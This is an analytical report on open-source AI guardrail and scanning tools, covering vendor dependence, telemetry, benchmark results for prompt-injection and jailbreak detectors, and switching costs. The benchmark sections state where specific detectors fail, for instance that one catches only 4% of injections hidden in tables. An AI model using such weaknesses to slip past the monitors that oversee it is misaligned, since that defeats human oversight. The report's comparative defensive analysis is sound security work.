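Snyk Agent Scan depends on Snyk's servers for its main job. The client, which is licensed under Apache 2.0, searches a machine for agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, reads their configuration files and collects their skills. If it finds a local MCP server, it asks the user for permission to start it, because it can get the tool descriptions only from a running server. The client runs some checks itself and sends the material to Snyk's analysis service for the rest.

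Snyk says the data it receives includes skills, agent applications, tool names and tool descriptions. According to a newer version of Snyk's instructions, which the chat-software company TypingMind reproduces in *Snyk Agent Scan*, Snyk also receives MCP server configurations, and the client removes secrets before sending anything. Snyk says its scanner does not store or log what passes through the agent's tools. If an agent uses a calendar, Snyk receives the calendar tool's name and description, but not who is meeting whom. Descriptions can still be sensitive. An outsider would learn something useful about a company from the description of a tool that "approves refunds under $5,000 without review".

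The client needs a Snyk token, a kind of password that comes with a Snyk account. In Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a hands-on review from May, the scan command run without a token stopped at once with a request for one, so the reviewer did not get even the local checks. The inspect command, which lists components without judging them, worked and correctly sorted the 22 files of one skill. One reviewer's test on one Mac is enough to establish what the program does without a token, but it did not measure how well Snyk detects attacks. The whole repository was 7.2 megabytes, far too small to contain a sizable detection model. Real Python, a site for programmers, likewise describes the tool as running against Snyk's hosted service, with a monthly cap on tests in the free plan.

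The scanner depended less on its vendor when the start-up Invariant Labs developed it under the name MCP-scan. Invariant's *Scanning with mcp-scan scan* describes a local-only option, in which users supplied an OpenAI key and the program checked tool descriptions with a language model without contacting Invariant's service. Invariant acknowledged that the results were less accurate. A user called niranjan4r later reported in *--local-only flag not supported for scan command (contradicts documentation)* that the scan command rejected the option. It is missing from Snyk's current list of commands, and Gearscope found no way to run the analysis locally. Anyone who had chosen the scanner for this feature lost it in an update, and the owner did not need to change the licence to remove it.

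In principle, an adopter could bring it back by writing its own analysis service and pointing the client to it. The client has a setting for the service's address, and the licence allows any change to the code. The adopter would have to build its own detection, which is most of the work, and couldn't contribute the result to the original project because Snyk doesn't accept outside code.

Keeping an old copy of the client is less useful than with most open-source programs. Version 0.5 uses an interface to the analysis service dated September 2025, while version 0.6 uses one dated July 2026, and Snyk plans to deprecate the 0.5 line. If Snyk also shuts down the older interface, copies of 0.5 will still install and start, but the service will no longer analyse their findings.

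Snyk also restricts how adopters use the service. It treats large-scale scanning through the standard interface as abuse and blocks the accounts involved, though it offers separate interfaces for registries that want to include its results. It advises against building production systems on the free client's output, because the format may change without notice, and offers paying customers a stable integration. Snyk disclosed at the time that version 0.5.0 attached a lasting anonymous ID to each user's scans and let users opt out. Neither the ID nor the opt-out appears in its later instructions, so it is unclear whether Snyk removed both or only the opt-out.

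Snyk's commercial platform is called Evo. Snyk's *Evo Agent Scan* advertises scheduled scans, an inventory of every developer's machine and a record of which components the company has approved. Evo scores each category of risk from 0 to 1,000 and by default raises an issue at 600. It also assesses local MCP servers differently from the free client. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, Evo looks each one up in a catalogue that Snyk maintains instead of starting it, which is safer because starting an unknown server means running its commands. But a local server that isn't in the catalogue is labelled "Discovery only" and gets no risk assessment. Servers that a company has written for its own use will presumably often fall into this group, even though nobody outside the company has checked them.

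### NeMo Guardrails: a local library that reports back

NeMo Guardrails is much closer to a complete tool in one download. The library runs inside the adopter's application, the rules are in the adopter's own files, and the models behind the checks can run on the adopter's hardware. Users' messages go elsewhere only if the developer chooses a model or check that runs elsewhere. For instance, NVIDIA notes that the connectors to the vendors AutoAlign and Clavata each need a key from that vendor. Since version 0.24, every built-in check has had a manifest, a structured description of its requirements and behaviour. NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference* shows how a manifest can declare that a check sends users' text to a remote service, and which one, so a privacy officer can look this up without reading the code.

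NVIDIA charges for operating the software at scale. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Microservice for Production* compares the free library with a packaged service that NVIDIA built on it. Both have the same guardrail functions, but NVIDIA AI Enterprise customers also get support and a system designed to keep running when one machine fails. Users of the free library have to handle machine failures themselves and ask the community for help.

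In May 2026, version 0.22 added telemetry, which NVIDIA listed as one of the release's three major features. It is on by default. The library sends a report whenever an application sets up its guardrails and another every ten minutes while the program runs, or 144 a day for a chatbot that never stops. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* documents all 19 fields:

| Subject | What each report contains |
|---|---|
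| The report | Random session ID, time, start-up or periodic report, name of the NVIDIA product |
| The machine | Operating system, platform details, Python version |
| The installation | Library version, engine, whether it runs as a library, a server or a command-line program |
| The configuration | Colang version, number and types of rails, number of custom dialogue flows, whether tracing, streaming and a knowledge base are on |
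| Other companies' products | Names of the model providers, list of active built-in features |

The list of active features is probably the most valuable to NVIDIA. It has 24 possible entries, and more than half are other companies' products, including Cisco AI Defense, CrowdStrike's AIDR, Trend Micro and Guardrails AI. NVIDIA can therefore estimate how many running systems use each connector, and in what combinations. CrowdStrike knows its own customers but doesn't have this information about Cisco's. NVIDIA may publish charts of the most popular features, which would give the other vendors some of this information. It added its free alternative to PrivateAI in January, four months before the telemetry, so these data can't have prompted that decision, but they could well inform its next decision about whether to offer a free alternative to another company's product.

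The figures have gaps. An adopter who connects a service through custom code, as Palo Alto Networks does, won't show up under that service's name. The library sends nothing during automated tests, because NVIDIA wants to count real deployments. Adopters who care most about privacy will opt out.

The reports seem to pose little privacy risk to adopters. They exclude prompts, responses, model names, keys, web addresses, file paths, usernames and the text of the rules. The session ID changes each time the program restarts, so NVIDIA can't use it to connect one run with the next. The reports also exclude IP addresses, but the server that receives them can still see the address they come from, and adopters have to trust NVIDIA not to keep it.

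Adopters can check most of this. The library tries to save a copy of each report in a local file before sending it, but sends the report even if saving fails. Adopters can opt out with a setting specific to NeMo Guardrails, the general DO_NOT_TRACK setting that some other programs also use, or an empty file named "do_not_track" in the library's configuration folder. They have to do this before the program starts, since a running program keeps reporting until someone restarts it. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* adds that opting out does not affect what a separately configured model provider collects.

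The guardrails work the same if an adopter blocks the telemetry or NVIDIA's telemetry server goes offline. NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.telemetry*, describes a single attempt to send data in the background, which times out after five seconds and ignores any error.

### Whether the hosted parts are a fair exchange

Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping some parts on their own servers. Promptfoo's hosted default lets a student without a model red-team a chatbot within minutes, while paying customers cover the cost. A hosted service can also be more up to date, because when the vendor adds a new attack, every user gets it in the next scan. The vendor also sees more than any single adopter does. Invariant Labs, for example, collected tool descriptions to study how they changed over time, which could reveal that a previously harmless tool had acquired hidden instructions.

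Safety may explain why Promptfoo hosts some of its plugins. Generating harmful-content tests requires a model that will write abusive requests, which most commercial models refuse to do, and Promptfoo has some reason not to give such a model to everyone. Safety is a weaker explanation for hosting the insurance and e-commerce plugins. Customers who pay for Enterprise On-Prem can also run all of the plugins on their own networks. The reason for hosting most of the plugins is therefore likely to be commercial.

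Adopters get code that can't do the whole job alone. Anyone may fork Snyk's client, but the fork would only be an inventory program unless its developers built a new analysis service. Publishing the client also earns much less trust than publishing the whole system would, because outsiders can read how the client gathers tool descriptions but not how Snyk decides that one is malicious. This may be fine for a developer checking a laptop, but a bank that requires the scan before every release is in a weaker position because Snyk can change the terms, limits or results at any time.

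Adopters can find out how much they depend on a vendor by running the tool on a test machine disconnected from the internet. Of these three, NeMo Guardrails with local models would lose the least functionality and Snyk Agent Scan the most.

| Part | Promptfoo | Snyk Agent Scan | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | Open, runs locally | Open, runs locally | Open, runs inside the adopter's application |
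| Detection rules | Adopter's own checks run locally; red-team grading runs locally or at Promptfoo | Some checks in the client, the rest at Snyk | Built-in checks and the adopter's own files |
| Model weights | Adopter can supply a model; models for remote-only tests stay with Promptfoo | None in the download | Adopter can run open-weight models such as Llama Guard |
| Test generators | Some work with the adopter's model; others only at Promptfoo or in the paid edition | Not applicable | Not applicable |
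| Hosted inference | Default if the adopter has configured no model | Required for every scan | Optional, from a provider the adopter chooses |
| Results store | Local unless the adopter shares or syncs results | Local for the free client; Evo for paying customers | Adopter's own logs |
| Management console | Local viewer free; company-wide view paid | Evo, commercial | Central configuration in the paid service |
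| Telemetry | On by default, may include an email address; can be turned off | Scans send component data to Snyk; early 0.5 versions added a lasting anonymous ID | On by default, without prompts or usernames; can be turned off |
| What still works without the vendor's servers | Evaluations and part of the red teaming | A list of installed components | Everything except checks and models hosted elsewhere |

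## What adopters gain, and how well the tools work

### The benefits and their conditions

Adopters of an open-source tool pay for computing but not for a licence. Small detection models are cheap to run. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 detection systems, put the cost of LLM Guard at about 1.3 cents per 1,000 prompts. Qwen3Guard, a much larger open-weight model from Alibaba, cost 13 cents per 1,000 prompts on a rented graphics processor that handled one prompt at a time, and about 0.4 cents on a cheaper processor that handled hundreds at once.

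These figures leave out idle time. A bank whose chatbot gets a million messages a month would pay about $4 at the lowest of these rates, but about $1,100 if it reserved the processor around the clock at $1.50 an hour. It could also rent the detector and pay by the amount of text processed. Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of 4 cents per million tokens (word fragments) for running Meta's free model.

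Staff time will usually cost more than computing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails*, companies introducing one open guardrail run it for a week on default settings, then each department adjusts its sensitivity. Peter Albert, head of security at the database company InfluxData, advises adopters to validate such a tool as strictly as a commercial product, with regular checks of the software it depends on, internal attack exercises and an independent audit at least once a year. Staff also have to read the alerts. Buyers of a commercial guardrail still have some of this work, but they can ask the vendor for help.

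Adopters can keep prompts on their own systems, which matters a great deal to a bank or hospital, but only if every part of the tool runs there. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2 are small enough to make this easy. LlamaFirewall is harder to run in-house because it checks whether an agent is still pursuing its task using Llama 4 Maverick, a large model that many adopters would rent from a cloud provider. The provider would then receive the agent's reasoning and the customer's request.

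Adopters can also inspect the code and adapt it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) ran 12,000 prompts through LLM Guard and compared the results of checking each prompt as a whole and sentence by sentence. A bank could do the same with its own customers' messages and keep the better setting. Changing the underlying model takes more work. Meta's model card, which appears in Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, recommends training the detector further on examples from the adopter's own application, because a message that looks like an attack in one application may be normal in another. This requires labelled examples, which a company launching its first chatbot probably doesn't have.

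Researchers can test an open tool without the vendor's permission, and others can repeat the test later on the same version. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), for instance, uses LLM Guard as a baseline for judging new detectors. Results for a closed service can be much harder to check. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's benchmark paper, points out that a published figure for the commercial competitor Lakera Guard comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with the detector tuned for each customer.

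Finally, a free version lets buyers try a tool before paying for it. They can see how easily it fits into an application and how much it slows the application down. The free version may be a poor guide to how well the paid one detects attacks. When Protect AI introduced the second version of its free detector in *NEW to LLM Guard*, the company said it would also train more accurate models and offer them only to commercial partners.

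### How many people use the tools

Popularity can help a cautious buyer, since a tool with many users is more likely to have had its worst bugs found. But the published figures are hard to use. Protect AI's press release reported 2.5 million monthly downloads of LLM Guard, but the product page, *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy*, says only that people have downloaded the tool "over 2.5 million times", which reads like a total. *NEW to LLM Guard* gives 4.1 million downloads for the first detection model since its release in late November 2023. Around May 2025, Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* showed 228,378 downloads of the second model in the previous month, less than a tenth of the press release's figure, though the older model may still have had many downloads.

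The user figures for Promptfoo differ mainly because of their dates. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* credits it with more than 125,000 developers, a number the company gave when it raised money in July 2025. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, written by its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, in March 2026, reported more than 350,000 developers who had ever used it and 130,000 who were active each month. The monthly figure is more useful because many people try a free tool only once.

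The founders also wrote that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies, relied on Promptfoo. In July 2025, the company counted just over 30 Fortune 500 companies running its paid platform. If both numbers are right, roughly a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies using Promptfoo were paying customers. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are eight months apart, and the share is probably far lower among smaller organisations.

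Harvey reports that Guardrails AI has more than 250,000 downloads a month, but downloads are a poor measure of how many teams use it. Like most Python tools, it comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of software packages. Many software teams automatically test every change to their code. For each change, the testing service starts a fresh virtual machine, installs all the packages the program needs, runs the tests and deletes the machine. A team that makes 40 changes a day and works 22 days a month can therefore generate 880 downloads of the same guardrail each month. At that rate, fewer than 300 teams would account for all 250,000 downloads.

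Other things push the count down. The standard installer keeps a copy of each package on a developer's machine, so reinstalling a package usually doesn't add to the count. Some companies keep their own copy of PyPI, called a mirror, and thousands of employees can install a package from it after one recorded download. PyPI Stats suggests that mirrors hide downloads of popular packages and inflate the counts for rarer ones. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate", which is one reason PyPI doesn't display them. EuroSciPy's *PyPI in the face*, a talk about the machine-learning library scikit-learn, mentions a package that always fails to install but still gets 50,000 downloads a day.

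Automated downloads can also make an old product look popular. In September 2026 the download counter for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* showed almost 4.5 million, although Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2. Download counts are therefore most useful for tracking one package over time, and even then a single large user can distort them by changing its testing setup.

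Contributor counts are a crude measure of whether outsiders help to build a tool. The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors to Promptfoo. The company had 23 employees when it agreed to the sale, so most of these people were probably outsiders. But someone who corrected a spelling mistake counts the same as a founder, and there seems to be no public figure for the share of the code that outsiders wrote. At the other extreme, Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the repository of LLM Guard's detection model, lists two contributors and 11 changes. Protect AI says outsiders helped in other ways, through questions and complaints that showed where the first version was weak.

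### Open and commercial detectors on the same data

Few independent tests include both open and commercial guardrails. BELLS-O is the most useful recent one because it also measures delay and cost. None of its three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute awarded the project a grant. It tests 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised detectors, and the others are general models, such as GPT-5.2, that Waibl and colleagues asked whether a prompt was harmful.

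The test of plain harmful requests used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories, from weapons to privacy, and 300 harmless ones. Two researchers approved every prompt. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored 97%, well ahead of the others. This looked suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts, so Waibl and colleagues had a different model reword those prompts, and the score fell to 94%. The table shows selected final results, averaged over five runs. A false alarm is a harmless prompt that the system flags.

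| System | Open weights | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Yes | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | Yes | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Lakera Guard | No | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | No | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Yes | 87.6% | 0.1% | 0.16 s | $0.11 |
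| OpenAI's moderation service | No | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |

Open models take the top two places here, but Llama Guard 4, one of the best-known open detectors, comes last, so whether a detector is open is a poor guide to its quality. Settings also affect the scores. Qwen3Guard's score falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if prompts in its middle category, "controversial", don't count as harmful.

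Averages can also hide a weakness in the area an adopter cares about. In the category for scams, fraud and manipulation, one of 11, NVIDIA's model caught only 61% of the prompts and Llama Guard 4 caught 50%, so a bank might reject both. Each category has 100 prompts, so these percentages could be off by about nine points either way.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections were harder. Waibl and colleagues used four datasets with about 19,000 prompts for jailbreaks and two public datasets with 2,228 prompts for injections. They ran each test once.

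| System | Open weights | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Injections caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | No | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | No | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% | 1.25 s |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | Yes | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% | 2.46 s |
| PIGuard | Yes | 73% | 59% | 92% | under 1% | 0.21 s |
| LLM Guard | Yes | 63% | 50% | 63% | under 1% | 0.02 s |
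| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Yes | 52% | 31% | 58% | under 1% | 0.03 s |

Waibl and colleagues measured false alarms for jailbreaks by wrapping harmless requests in jailbreak language and counting it as an error if a detector flagged them. That choice is debatable, because a bank might be happy to block a customer who asks for opening hours in the form of an order to ignore all rules. Lakera's 82% false-alarm rate on these requests is therefore less serious than it looks. Its 20% rate on ordinary harmless prompts is harder to excuse, although the test used Lakera's default settings, which a paying customer would presumably adjust.

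Small differences in false alarm rates for injections matter more than they seem to. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. PIGuard, which caught 92% of injections with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, would flag about 92 attacks and 300 harmless messages. Lakera Guard would catch about four more attacks but flag more than 14,000 harmless messages. Few companies could check that many by hand, and if the guardrail blocked flagged messages automatically, thousands of customers would get no answer.

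The general models are slower and mostly more expensive. In these tests, GPT-5.2 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts, against 7 cents for PIGuard. The general models did better than the specialised open detectors on jailbreaks but worse than PIGuard and Lakera Guard on injections. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, since Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harm, not injections. Upgrading to general models newer than those tested may not help much with missed attacks, because newer or larger versions within a model family mostly raised fewer false alarms and seldom caught more attacks.

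BELLS-O doesn't test agents, multi-turn conversations or real customer traffic, and it doesn't cover red-teaming tools or scanners. Two other studies provide some evidence on open detectors. In one, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open models on 79,331 samples. The best, a smaller version of Qwen's guard, missed 16% of the unsafe samples, while larger models such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75%. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard missed only 30% of harmful requests and gpt-oss-safeguard only 11%. One reason for the difference may be that Harsh and colleagues count profanity as unsafe, while BELLS-O has no such category.

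In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested guardrails against instructions hidden in emails and tables, which is closer to what an agent meets in practice. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Protect AI's second detection model, the free one used in LLM Guard, caught 58% and 4%. Mozilla.ai published its code, so anyone can check these results.

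### Developers' own results

Protect AI's own figures for the same model are much better. According to the model card, the model caught 99.74% of injections in a test on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on, with an overall accuracy of 95.25%. These figures may be accurate, but Protect AI chose the datasets, and the attacks in them may have resembled those in the training data. The choice of dataset can greatly affect the result: in BELLS-O, LLM Guard caught 85% of the injections in one public dataset and 40% in the other. Protect AI also discloses in the card that the model handles only English and doesn't detect jailbreaks, so an adopter who read it would expect LLM Guard's poor jailbreak score.

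Meta's results for LlamaFirewall show a similar gap. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2 as showing "clear state of the art performance". According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*, it caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's own dataset when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. In BELLS-O it caught 52% of jailbreaks with 31% false alarms. The false-alarm rate is a little unfair to Meta because it depends heavily on one dataset in which every harmless prompt contains the same sentence. But Prompt Guard 2 also had a low detection rate for injections in one of BELLS-O's public datasets, where it caught only 23%, compared with 93% in the other.

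Meta also tested all of LlamaFirewall in AgentDojo, a public environment for attacking agents. The attack success rate was 17.6% without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. This is better evidence because it measures whether attacks succeed, not just whether a detector flags them, and because others can use the same environment. The result still comes from the developer, though. It doesn't contradict the BELLS-O result, which covers only the Prompt Guard part.

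Vendors' benchmarks also tend to favour their publishers. Waibl and colleagues note that Guardrails AI's index of 24 guardrails ranks the company's own products first in most categories. Even when a test is independent, buyers can hear about it from the vendor that won. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's open Granite Guardian models led GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's research centre. GuardBench is a serious test, but it doesn't measure delay or cost, and IBM would have had less reason to write about it if another company had won.

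An adopter can avoid much of this by running its own comparison on a few hundred real messages from its application and some attacks that would be especially harmful to it. The results would probably be a better guide than any public ranking. CeSIA's *BELLS-O*, the software behind the benchmark, puts about 30 guardrails behind a single interface, so most of the work is in collecting and labelling the messages.

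### Whether publishing a detector helps attackers

Attackers can study open detectors too, which is the main objection to them. But secrecy is weak protection, because anyone who uses a product with a closed detector can see what it blocks, and a popular product has many users. Designers of encryption have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. The comparison is imperfect because a detector has no key, so publishing it does help attackers somewhat. Adopters can partly offset this by training the model further on their own data and keeping that version and their settings private.

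Publication also lets defenders find weaknesses. Without access to Protect AI's detector, Mozilla.ai could not have shown how badly the detector does on tables, and adopters would have had only the company's 99.74% figure to go by. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Sahana Chennabasappa of Meta argues that closed safety systems lack the transparency that increasingly complex AI applications need. Meta has an interest in saying so, but it also uses LlamaFirewall in its own products and would suffer if publication made the tool useless. It is unclear how much publication helps attackers in practice. BELLS-O doesn't measure this, because it leaves out attacks developed against a particular system.

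How well a detector works matters less if a company doesn't rely on it alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no single layer of defence is enough and recommends several independent ones, each covering the failures of the others. Meta makes a similar case for its first Prompt Guard, arguing that an attack has to get past both the detector and the safety training of the model behind it. If the two layers fail independently, and 20% of attacks get past one and 10% get past the other, 2% get past both.

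Detectors' errors often aren't independent. PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector all started from versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, and probably miss some of the same attacks, so combining them may add less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Limits on what an agent can do are less likely to fail along with a detector. The survey recommends isolating an agent's tools and requiring a person to review any action that can't be undone. If a bank's agent needs an employee's approval to send money, an injection that gets past every detector still can't send money unless the employee approves it.

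## How dependence forms and what leaving costs

A tool that suits an adopter today may be the wrong one in two years if a better detector exists or the tool's owner has lost interest in it. Whether the adopter then changes tools depends largely on its switching costs. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) defines a buyer as having switching costs when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. The investment can be equipment or the weeks a team spent learning a product. An adopter is locked in when these costs keep it with a tool it would otherwise leave.

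### Cheap at first, expensive later

In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Supplying the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing firms costs the customer s. In the second period, the firm that made the first sale can charge almost c₂ + s, because its rival can't profitably charge less than c₂ and the customer would pay s to switch. Both firms foresee this, so they bid the price of the first sale down to c₁ − s. The customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as with no switching cost.

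Suppose a security tool costs the vendor $30,000 a year to supply, and leaving it costs the customer another $30,000. The model predicts a price of zero in the first year and $60,000 in the second. The customer loses nothing overall, because the first year is priced $30,000 below cost and the second $30,000 above it.

Farrell and Klemperer warn that outcomes are usually worse than this, and think switching costs are on balance more likely to raise prices. Low prices followed by high ones also distort behavior. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, whose owner will print too little. Similarly, adopters of a red-teaming tool that is free to install but charges for attacks above a limit could test less often than they should. The model also assumes that the customer who gets the low price later pays the high one,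 but in AI security a developer often installs the free tool and another department gets the bill two years later.

Under a permissive licence, the owner can't start charging in the second period for code the adopter already has. It has to charge the higher price for what Klemperer calls follow-on products, such as service or refills. For a security tool, these are mainly hosted analysis, newer detection models and support. The owner can also benefit by doing less work, for example by updating the detection rules twice a year instead of every week.

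### When the competitor is free

*Lock-in Strategy in Software Competition* (Zhu and Zhou, 2012) models whether a seller of closed software gains from lock-in when its competitor is open source. The model, set out in the mathematical appendix, places customers along a line from 0 to 1 according to taste, with the closed product at one end and the open one at the other. Customers also differ in how much they value software overall. The model has two periods. The open program is free in both, and everyone knows it will stay free. In the second period, customers of the closed product can buy the upgrade, keep the old version or move to the open program, which carries a switching cost of s.

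If every customer upgrades, the vendor's total profit is x(1 − x), where x is the average of its two prices. This is largest at x = ½, whatever the switching cost s. The vendor therefore charges ½ − s and then ½ + s, wins a quarter of the customers and earns ¼. With s at 0.2, its prices are 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, but its profit is the same because customers foresee the higher second price and won't join without an equal discount on the first. If s is above a certain level, some customers keep the old version, and the vendor earns less than the ¼ it would earn with no switching cost.

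The result depends on customers looking ahead. If they consider only the first period, the vendor earns at least as much with lock-in as without it. Zhu and Zhou proved this for part of the range and checked the rest numerically. Lock-in also lowers total welfare, according to the abstract of *Lock-In Strategy in Software Competition*, although some customers gain.

How much of this carries over to AI security is debatable. In the model, the free program's owner has nothing else to sell, while an AI security vendor usually owns both the free tool and the paid service attached to it. The licence keeps the existing code free forever, but it doesn't limit the price of the hosted service or guarantee another detection model. So adopters get only part of the commitment that protects customers in the model. I also expect many adopters to be short-sighted, since a developer who installs a scanner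 in an afternoon seldom works out what removing it would involve.

No customer in the model switches, because the vendor sets its second price just low enough to prevent it. Low customer turnover is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's customers are happy.

### When leaving pays

An adopter should leave when the discounted gain from the new tool exceeds the switching cost:

G₁/(1 + r) + G₂/(1 + r)² + … + G_T/(1 + r)^T > S

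G is the yearly gain from the new tool, counting lower fees, less upkeep and smaller expected losses from attacks. T is the number of years the adopter expects to use it, r is the discount rate, and S is the one-off cost of switching.

By the same rule, if leaving costs a bank $40,000, the discount rate is 10% and the bank plans three years ahead, the owner can make the tool cost about $16,000 a year more than an otherwise equal alternative before the bank would save money by leaving.

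T, the horizon, is probably the hardest part to estimate. More than a quarter of the tools in the Agent Security Index had an acquisition record in October, so a bank that leaves one owner's tool may have to move again soon. A short horizon makes staying look better, but waiting also has a drawback, because S usually grows with every rule and report the adopter adds.

Economists have measured switching costs in some other markets. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that switching banks costs Norwegian borrowers about 4% of their loan. They also cite a study of US federal agencies in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it. No estimate of switching costs seems to exist for AI security tools, so adopters have to make their own.

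### The layers of dependence

Adopters of LLM Guard were never locked into its code, but they did depend on its owner's work. Ben (2026) points out in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the tool still installs and its MIT licence still applies, even though its repository is archived. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but Ben's list of what adopters have lost is credible. Nobody upstream will fix a vulnerability in LLM Guard, keep it compatible with newer versions of the large libraries it needs, update its secrets scanner to recognise a new provider's keys or retrain its detection models. Adopters can do all of this themselves in a fork.

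Configuration languages create a stronger tie. Colang, the language for NeMo Guardrails, describes a conversation as a series of events, such as a user's message, a model's response or a call to a tool. The adopter writes flows that recognise patterns in these events and determine what happens next. A bank might have one flow for customers who ask about a blocked card and another for those who ask for investment advice. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* describes version 2.0 as a complete overhaul of the language and the software that runs it. Version 2.0 is still in beta, and 1.0 remains the default.

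Even moving between the two versions of Colang takes work. NVIDIA's *Migrating from Colang 1 to Colang 2* describes a converter that finds and replaces text, such as changing "define flow" to "flow" and "execute" to "await". Some symbols have changed meaning. Three dots could stand for any message in Colang 1, but in Colang 2 they only tell the model to generate something. NVIDIA says the converter misses some cases and that adopters should always review its output by hand. The converter accepts only older versions of Colang and produces only newer ones, so a bank moving to another company's guardrail would have to rewrite its flows.

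Not every adopter needs Colang, though. NeMo Guardrails now has two engines, which share a configuration format. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the older engine, LLMRails, runs custom dialogue flows, while the newer IORails is built for fast checks on inputs, outputs and tools. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 86 built-in checks that a developer can switch on by name. LLMRails runs 80 of them, and IORails runs 67 without Colang. An adopter that uses only these 67 would have to replace a list of names to leave, which is far less work than translating dialogue flows.

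Custom rules also take work to maintain. In version 0.24, NVIDIA removed one way for custom checks to report their results and renamed the actions that call three outside services, including Fiddler. It updated its own flows, but adopters had to edit theirs. An adopter comparing tools should count this maintenance as part of the work of staying with the current one.

Connectors are easy to overlook because they take little effort to set up. A bank that reaches CrowdStrike's detector through NeMo Guardrails can keep its CrowdStrike contract if it changes frameworks, but it needs a new connection and must retest what happens when the service is slow or unavailable.

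Stored test results are harder to replace. Suppose a bank's quarterly reports to its auditor show the success rate of attacks on its chatbot falling from 8% to 2%. A different red-teaming tool generates different attacks and grades them differently, so it might report 6% for the same chatbot on the same day. If the bank switches tools, it can export the old results, but the new ones won't be comparable. It would have to run both tools for a quarter or two and explain the difference to the auditor.

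Retraining staff on a new tool is a learning cost in Farrell and Klemperer's terms. Staff who learn a second tool still know the first, so they could go back later with little retraining. Trying another tool is therefore less risky than it looks, as long as the bank keeps its old configuration.

### Replacing four scanners

LLM Guard has more than 35 scanners, but Ben reports that most teams use only a few, typically those for personal data, secrets, prompt injection and toxicity. Suppose a bank runs these four and decides to replace them. An invented budget, at $800 a day for staff, might look like this:

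| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| List the scanners in use and every place where the code calls them | 3 |
| Connect the replacements and carry over the blocking decisions | 10 |
| Rebuild the restoring of masked personal data | 5 |
| Retune the thresholds | 15 |
| Run the old and new checks side by side and review the differences | 10 |
| Update compliance records and train staff | 7 |
| Total | 50 ($40,000) |

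The bank could replace each scanner separately. For personal data, it could use Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, but Ben notes that it doesn't scan for secrets. The bank would also need a secrets scanner and one or two detection models for injections and toxicity, each with its own updates.

Masked data is the most likely source of unexpected problems. LLM Guard can replace a customer's name with a placeholder before the prompt reaches the model, store both in an object called a Vault, and put the name back into the answer. If the new tool masks names but doesn't restore them, customers will get letters addressed to a placeholder. Blocking rules also have to be carried over. LLM Guard reports whether a prompt passed, and the bank's own code determines what to do next. That code may block a password but only log a rude remark, and someone has to find these rules and reproduce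 them.

Setting a new threshold takes the most time. A detection model typically gives each message a score, and the bank blocks messages that score above the threshold. The old threshold is useless for a new model, because two models trained on different examples can score the same message quite differently. A slightly wrong threshold can be expensive. If the bank gets one million harmless messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.5% blocks an extra 5,000 of them. If one in ten of those leads to a phone call that costs the bank $5, the mistake costs more than $900,000 a year, over twenty times the price of the whole migration.

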